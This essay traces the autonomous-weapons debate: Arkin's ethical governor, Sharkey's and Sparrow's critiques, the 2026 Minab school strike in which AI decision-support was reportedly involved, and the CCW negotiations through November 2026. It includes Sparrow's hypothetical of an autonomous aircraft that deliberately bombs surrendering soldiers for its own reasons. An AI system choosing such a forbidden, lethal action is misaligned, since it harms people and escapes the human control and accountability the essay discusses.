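Arkin's governor does a little more than solve the easy problem, because it can refuse to attack when the harm is too great. But it takes the answer to the hard problem from its table. Somebody has to decide that level 2 allows a "low" amount of damage, and that the people in a taxi count as low. Lawyers could examine and argue about the table before a war, which they cannot do with a commander's instinct. But whoever fills in the table hasn't yet seen the village, and may not know, for example, that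 an attack there would turn the local population against the army.

Commanders have no agreed measure either. Sharkey acknowledged that they have to make such decisions almost every day and in the end use "a subjective metric". Without an agreed measure, no one could prove that either a machine or a person had judged correctly, so its absence does not show that a machine would judge worse. Sharkey therefore needed another argument for leaving the decision to people, and he based it on accountability.

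### What the governor takes for granted

Sharkey's more practical objection was that the governor depends on other systems to identify what is in front of the robot, and those systems did not exist. He pointed out that the governor itself could not distinguish "a granny in a wheelchair" from a tank. Arkin's team acknowledged the dependence and described accurate target discrimination as a major assumption of the research. In the simulated tests, the drone identified the enemy before the governor ran.

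Sharkey overstated his case when he added that the governor had no "inference engine". The prototype contained a simple logic interpreter, which checked facts about the target against the rules. But it could not supply the facts, and it had no common sense to rely on if they were wrong.

Sharkey also disliked the language of the project. Arkin proposed giving a robot a form of guilt, a single number that would go up each time someone told the robot it had broken a rule. Once the number passed a maximum, the robot would no longer be allowed to take any lethal action. Sharkey compared this to a thermostat and thought "weapons disabler" would be a more honest name. Shutting down a weapon after repeated mistakes is a sensible safety feature, but a politician who hears that a robot feels guilt may think it understands what it has done. In 2012, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon,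 raised a related worry that treating machines as moral agents distracts people from writing good rules for using them.

Sharkey feared that the promise of an artificial conscience would excuse early deployment. In *Ethical Robots in Warfare*, Arkin listed a similar objection, that the military might co-opt his research to justify other political agendas, but said he lacked the space to answer it properly.

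In his later *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin described his research as "baby-steps" and supported a moratorium on deployment until the technology met international standards. He thought a permanent ban was premature because nobody yet knew whether robots might protect civilians better than soldiers do. In a paper in a UN disarmament collection (UNODA, 2017), he still called the field basic research and thought that use in war was probably "a decade or two away". Others did not wait for this research. If Kokhanovskyy's account of the Ukrainian test is accurate, those drones attacked whatever they saw and had nothing like Arkin's governor on board.

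### Who answers for a robot's war crime?

Sharkey argued that people should judge proportionality because we can hold them accountable for their errors. He compared punishing a robot to threatening to break the door off a washing machine that had left stains. Responsibility would have to fall on someone in the chain of people behind the robot, but he had told Keller that it is hard to decide whom to blame.

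Sparrow had made a stronger argument two years earlier in *Killer Robots*. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. It does this for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and not because of a malfunction. This would be a war crime if a person did it, but Sparrow thought we could not fairly blame anyone for what the machine did.

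The programmers may have warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong people. If it learns from experience, the programmers cannot predict all its choices, just as parents cannot predict all the choices of their grown-up children. The commanding officer sent the weapon out, but if it really chooses its own targets, the officer did not control the choice. The machine cannot be blamed either, because it cannot suffer and so cannot be punished. Sparrow compared such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to fully control them but are not responsible for their own actions. He thinks a just war requires that someone can justly be held responsible for each death, so he concluded that using these weapons would be unethical.

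Sparrow's argument supports Sharkey less than it seems to, because it is about machines with something like beliefs and values of their own, which Sharkey thought robots lacked. Sparrow accepted that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still comparable to other long-range weapons that can go astray. It is easier to find someone to blame when the robot is more limited. If Sharkey was right, a commander who sends a robot into a town knows, or ought to know, that it cannot tell civilians from fighters. We can blame that commander for recklessness, much as we would blame someone who shelled the town without looking.

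In practice, each person in the chain can still blame someone else. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) tried to address this with a prototype that advises operators about their responsibility before a mission. A signature at the start helps establish who sent the robot, but that person still cannot foresee everything it will do. *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News* recommends legal standards for manufacturers and users that would make it possible to allocate responsibility.

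In an online survey for the Army project, Arkin found that 40% of respondents would hold an autonomous robot responsible for its lethal errors to a significant extent. The typical respondent was a young, well-educated man who liked technology, so the figure may not hold for the general public. But if many people are willing to blame the machine, the officers who sent it may find it easier to avoid blame.

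Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, rejected Sparrow's premise that responsibility is the crucial moral question. A family whose child has died may care more about whether the weapon made such deaths less likely than about whom a court could convict. Still, accountability and safety are connected, because an officer who expects to answer for a mistake has a reason to check the target again.

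### The school in Minab

Keeping a person in charge does not guarantee that check. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, American forces used Maven, a decision-support system from the software company Palantir. It proposes or ranks targets, and a person decides. Newsweek reported in November, in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that Maven had helped the forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children.

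The deaths are much better established than their cause. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in September in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

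On this account, Maven was not an autonomous weapon, and Minab is not an example of a robot choosing to kill. Minab also does not show that a machine acting alone would have done better. If the intelligence was out of date, Arkin's governor could have failed in the same way, because a rule against attacking schools works only if the robot's data identifies the building as a school.

The strike is more awkward for anyone who thinks human approval is enough. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds. Many people can work on them at once, so we can't infer how long anyone spent on the school, but at that pace there is strong pressure to trust the list. In 2012 Sharkey wanted commanders to weigh each decision using their experience and awareness of the situation, which takes more than approving a recommendation.

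In 2007, Sparrow imagined a fighter pilot whose computer uses AI to label objects as friend or foe, and asked whether we could still hold the pilot responsible if the label was wrong. The person who approved the Minab strike may have been in a similar position, or may have ignored a warning that should have stopped it. The degree of blame would be very different in each case, and the public cannot tell which happened without the Pentagon's findings.

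## From the article to the treaty talks

Sharkey had wanted international rules on armed robots since 2007, but no international body was drafting any when his article came out. In September 2009 he met three other academics in Sheffield to found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which would press for such rules. The others were Jürgen Altmann, a German physicist who studies arms control; Peter Asaro, an American philosopher of technology; and Robert Sparrow.

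In their founding statement, they asked governments to start discussing arms control for military robots. They proposed a ban on developing, deploying or using armed autonomous systems, on the principle that machines should not decide to kill people. This was stricter than the conditional ban Sharkey had proposed in March 2008, because the principle included no test that a robot could pass and would rule out even one with perfect vision.

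They also wanted governments to discuss limits on the range and weapons of human-controlled robots, bans on nuclear-armed robots and robot weapons in space, and whether robots make it easier to start a war. Sharkey had not objected to human-controlled robots in 2008, so the longer list probably owes more to Altmann, who has long worried about weapons that make relations between states less stable. A long-range armed drone near a border may tempt the neighbouring country to shoot first, whether or not a person controls the drone.

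Not everyone took the group seriously. In October 2010 the technology site The Register reported its demands under a headline about "fruitcake profs".

### From four academics to a campaign

Human Rights Watch had more experience of winning treaties, having campaigned for the bans on anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions. It published *Losing Humanity* with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic in November 2012, two days before the Pentagon issued its directive on autonomy in weapons. *Losing Humanity* called for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons before any army had them. It counted a weapon as fully autonomous even if a person supervised it, as long as that person had too little chance to intervene. It also asked roboticists to adopt a professional code of conduct, much as Sharkey had in 2007.

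In April 2013 Human Rights Watch and other organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London. ICRAC joined its steering committee, and Sharkey spoke at the launch and became one of the campaign's best-known scientists. The following month, at a session of the UN Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked governments to suspend work on such weapons until they had agreed on international rules. Pakistan called for a ban at the same session.

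The talks then moved to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts particular kinds of weapon through separate protocols, each binding only the states that join it. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. At their first meeting on autonomous weapons, in May 2014, Sharkey and Arkin argued opposing sides before the delegates. In 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which has met every year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

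In July 2015, more than 1,000 AI researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban. In 2018, more than 200 technology companies and 3,000 individuals pledged not to take part in developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons. The pledge is closer to the abstention that *No Evil Robots* recommends than to the candour Sharkey asked of his colleagues.

### What the article contributed

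It is hard to credit the 2008 article with any of this. Nothing in the public record shows that ICRAC, Human Rights Watch or a government acted because of it. Academics, including Sharkey himself, have cited it mainly as an early warning about American plans. Most of its points had appeared a year earlier in the *Guardian*, which diplomats and journalists are much more likely to read than *IEEE Intelligent Systems*. Sharkey then repeated them in a keynote, a newsletter and several longer papers. By the time *Losing Humanity* came out, it could cite his other work on whether robots can recognise civilians.

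The other founders brought their own arguments. Sparrow had published his a year before Sharkey's article, arguing that nobody could fairly be blamed for a robot's war crime, and campaigners have used it ever since. In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), Asaro argued that the laws of war and human rights law assume a person makes the decision to kill, so states have a duty not to hand it to an automated process. Sharkey's article does not contain Asaro's argument, which became more important to the campaign than Sharkey's doubts about sensors.

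Sharkey's personal influence is easier to see. He was already well known, he gave journalists quotable lines, and he helped found the group that took the issue to the UN. He would probably have done all this without writing for *IEEE Intelligent Systems*. The article may have had more effect on his own profession, but there is little evidence of that either. The 2015 letter mostly concerned an arms race in cheap weapons, which is closer to his *Guardian* piece than to his complaint that robots cannot recognise civilians.

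Some of his ideas resemble the "elements" for a future agreement that the expert group adopted on 4 September 2026. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a detailed Japanese account of the CCW documents, summarises them. Under these elements, states should suitably limit the types of target, the duration of an operation and the area it covers, and be able to stop the weapon where feasible. They should also guard against people trusting machines too much, and they cannot transfer responsibility to a machine. The limits on time and area follow the same reasoning as Sharkey's "kill box" of 2009, though military lawyers could easily have arrived at them without reading him.

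### From bad sensors to human control

In 2008 Sharkey's case rested mainly on what robots could not do. Campaigners soon added objections that would apply even to a robot that worked perfectly. Heyns suggested in 2013 that it might be wrong to let machines kill people even if they could obey the law. The British organisation Article 36 popularised the demand for "meaningful human control" over attacks. Stop Killer Robots (2022), as the campaign now calls itself, wanted a treaty to cover ethics and human rights law, and complained that some states insisted on discussing only the laws of war.

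The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions and unrelated to ICRAC, takes a similar view. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds, quoted in NPR's *Killer robots* (Foulkes, 2026), objects to an algorithm making life-and-death decisions and thinks this is "not something that you can fix with better technology". In August 2026 the UN and the Red Cross warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" (The Irish Times, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, 2026). Much of the public seems to agree. In a December 2018 Ipsos poll of 26 countries, 61% of adults opposed lethal autonomous weapons. Two-thirds of these opponents thought the weapons would cross a moral line, and just over half worried that nobody would be accountable.

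The change matters because machines have become much better at recognising objects. A campaign based on their failures at this would have grown weaker every year, and Sharkey's conditional ban of 2008 would have ended once a robot passed his test. An objection based on dignity would still apply, but campaigners also have to persuade people who care mostly about the number of deaths. If Arkin were right that robots would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths, and campaigners would have to explain why it was still justified.

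Dignity also gives little reason to object to a machine that shoots down missiles, so the Red Cross wants to prohibit only autonomous weapons that target people and those whose behaviour nobody can predict, and to restrict the rest. This is close to Canning's proposal to let machines target machines. According to Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, would make the first prohibition cover weapons that target people in practice as well as by design. That could include a robot said to target only rifles, if it shoots at them while people are holding them.

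Human control is hard to define in a treaty. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) describes delegates arguing in September 2025 over the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". A strict reading requires a person to approve each target, while a loose one is satisfied if an officer chooses where and when to release a drone over a stretch of front line. The Pentagon's directive leaves the same room for interpretation. The elements of 2026 call for responsible human command and control, which a military could also read loosely.

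### What governments want

The campaign counts 130 countries that support a legally binding agreement and about a dozen that oppose one. Votes in the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, show a similar division. In December 2024 a resolution on these weapons passed 166 to 3, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. The United States and Israel joined the opponents, and China abstained. These resolutions put pressure on the parties but do not bind them.

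Supporters of a treaty think general principles leave too much unspecified. The laws of war don't say, for example, how long a drone may search for targets or how far it may fly. They also worry about delay. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group, told Reuters in March that states would be "overtaken by technological developments" if they waited (report carried by Al-Monitor, 2026). States that want the Red Cross's two prohibitions also need new law, because these would forbid some attacks on lawful targets.

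The United States and Russia argue that existing law is enough. 日本時事新聞 reports that the American government defended its preference for a non-binding document in a paper of 4 November 2026. The paper argued that governments could revise such a document as technology and military practice changed, and apply it without waiting for ratification. The Americans also argued that autonomy, used properly, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The claim about civilians is close to Arkin's, though he was describing robots that did not yet exist.

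Sharkey's original argument helps opponents of a treaty more than he might like. If a robot cannot tell civilians from fighters, the laws of war already forbid sending it to hunt people in a town, so a treaty repeating this may look unnecessary. The best reply is that each government judges its own weapons, usually in secret, and may be too optimistic about them. A treaty with specific limits would give other governments a clearer standard to hold it to.

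Some governments are between the two camps. They accept some rules but doubt the value of a treaty without the main military powers. Japan told the UN in 2024 that it did not intend to develop lethal weapons that operate without any human involvement. But it wanted "effective" rules rather than legally binding ones, and thought that the states with the most advanced technology had to take part. Japan's concern is serious because its neighbours include Russia, China and North Korea, and a protocol they did not join would restrict Japan but not them.

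China has called for a ban but defines the banned weapons very narrowly. Its 2022 working paper, one of the proposals collected by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR, 2023), lists among the defining features of an unacceptable weapon that it cannot be switched off, a feature few armies would want.

In 1995 the parties to the CCW adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them in war, and 111 states had joined it by May 2026. This is a fair counterexample to Keller's claim that no weapon had ever been invented and then left unused. But blinding lasers were easier to give up because they were a narrow class of weapon with limited military value, whereas armies hope to use autonomy in almost everything.

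### The conference of November 2026

The expert group had moved slowly. In 2021, India, Cuba and others objected to most of its draft report, and the chair, unable to get agreement, had to issue a summary under his own name, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. In 2023 the parties told the group to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025), but did not decide what kind of instrument it would be. By September 2025, 42 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025).

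Human Rights Watch (2026) urged the group in September to adopt the draft as it stood or strengthen it. The version the group adopted disappointed many supporters. The Red Cross complained that it mostly restated general principles and no longer included a prohibition on unpredictable weapons, despite wide support for one.

Governments arrived at the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva on Monday 16 November with different plans. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft treaty within a year. A clear majority supported a slower version, with a binding protocol by 2028, and nearly 100 countries spoke in favour of binding negotiations, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). The United States proposed five more years of work on a non-binding document.

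| Plan | Intended result | Deadline | Expert meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft by the 2027 meeting of the parties | 25 days in 2027 |
| Majority proposal | New protocol | Draft by the 2028 meeting of the parties | 15 days a year |
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Adopted decision | Instrument of undecided legal force | Report to the 2028 meeting of the parties | 10 days a year |

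Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and the conference never adopted one. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites reports that Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union, and that delegates continued the talks informally to get around its veto. Two EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts.

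*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of the bargaining. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors, so he may be too quick to assign blame. But he records the changes to the text in useful detail. By Thursday evening, delegates had put the main parts of the majority's proposal in square brackets to show that they had not agreed on them. Someone had suggested replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", which would have repeated the 2023 mandate.

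On Friday afternoon the text proposed a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain. During the night this became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol, and then that presumption was dropped. At about two in the morning the wording was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both had been removed. The head of its delegation reportedly said Moscow had given him no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

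At 4:30 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November, negotiators announced that the parties had agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" explaining how the laws of war apply to these weapons. The expert group will report in 2028 and recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. This recommendation also requires consensus, so Russia or the United States can block it.

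"Elaborate" is a stronger word than it might seem from the argument over it. The UN committee that drafted the 2024 cybercrime convention had a Russian-sponsored mandate to "elaborate" a treaty. Losing "prohibitions and restrictions" probably matters more, because the group can now complete its task without forbidding anything. Still, the group must now write the document itself, when previously it only had to list elements. The United States also had to accept an earlier deadline than it wanted.

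The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, called the mandate a significant step forward. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke of a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half full or half empty (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). In 2023 António Guterres, the secretary-general, had urged states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

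Campaigners were angrier. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on the risks of AI, said states had settled for talking "for the 14th year, while these weapons enable atrocities". The Red Cross regretted the outcome and again asked for a treaty. Foulkes reports that another campaigner feared people would die because of the decision.

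The expert group meets next on 1 March 2027. Løvold thinks that states serious about a treaty will now have to pursue one elsewhere, as supporters of the landmine ban did in the 1990s when they could not get a strong enough agreement in the CCW. Stop Killer Robots (2026) had already suggested another route in August. Under Article 8 of the CCW, a state can send the secretary-general a written proposal for a new protocol, and if at least 65 parties agree, a conference must be held to negotiate it. Either route could start talks despite Russian and American objections, but neither country would have to join the resulting treaty.
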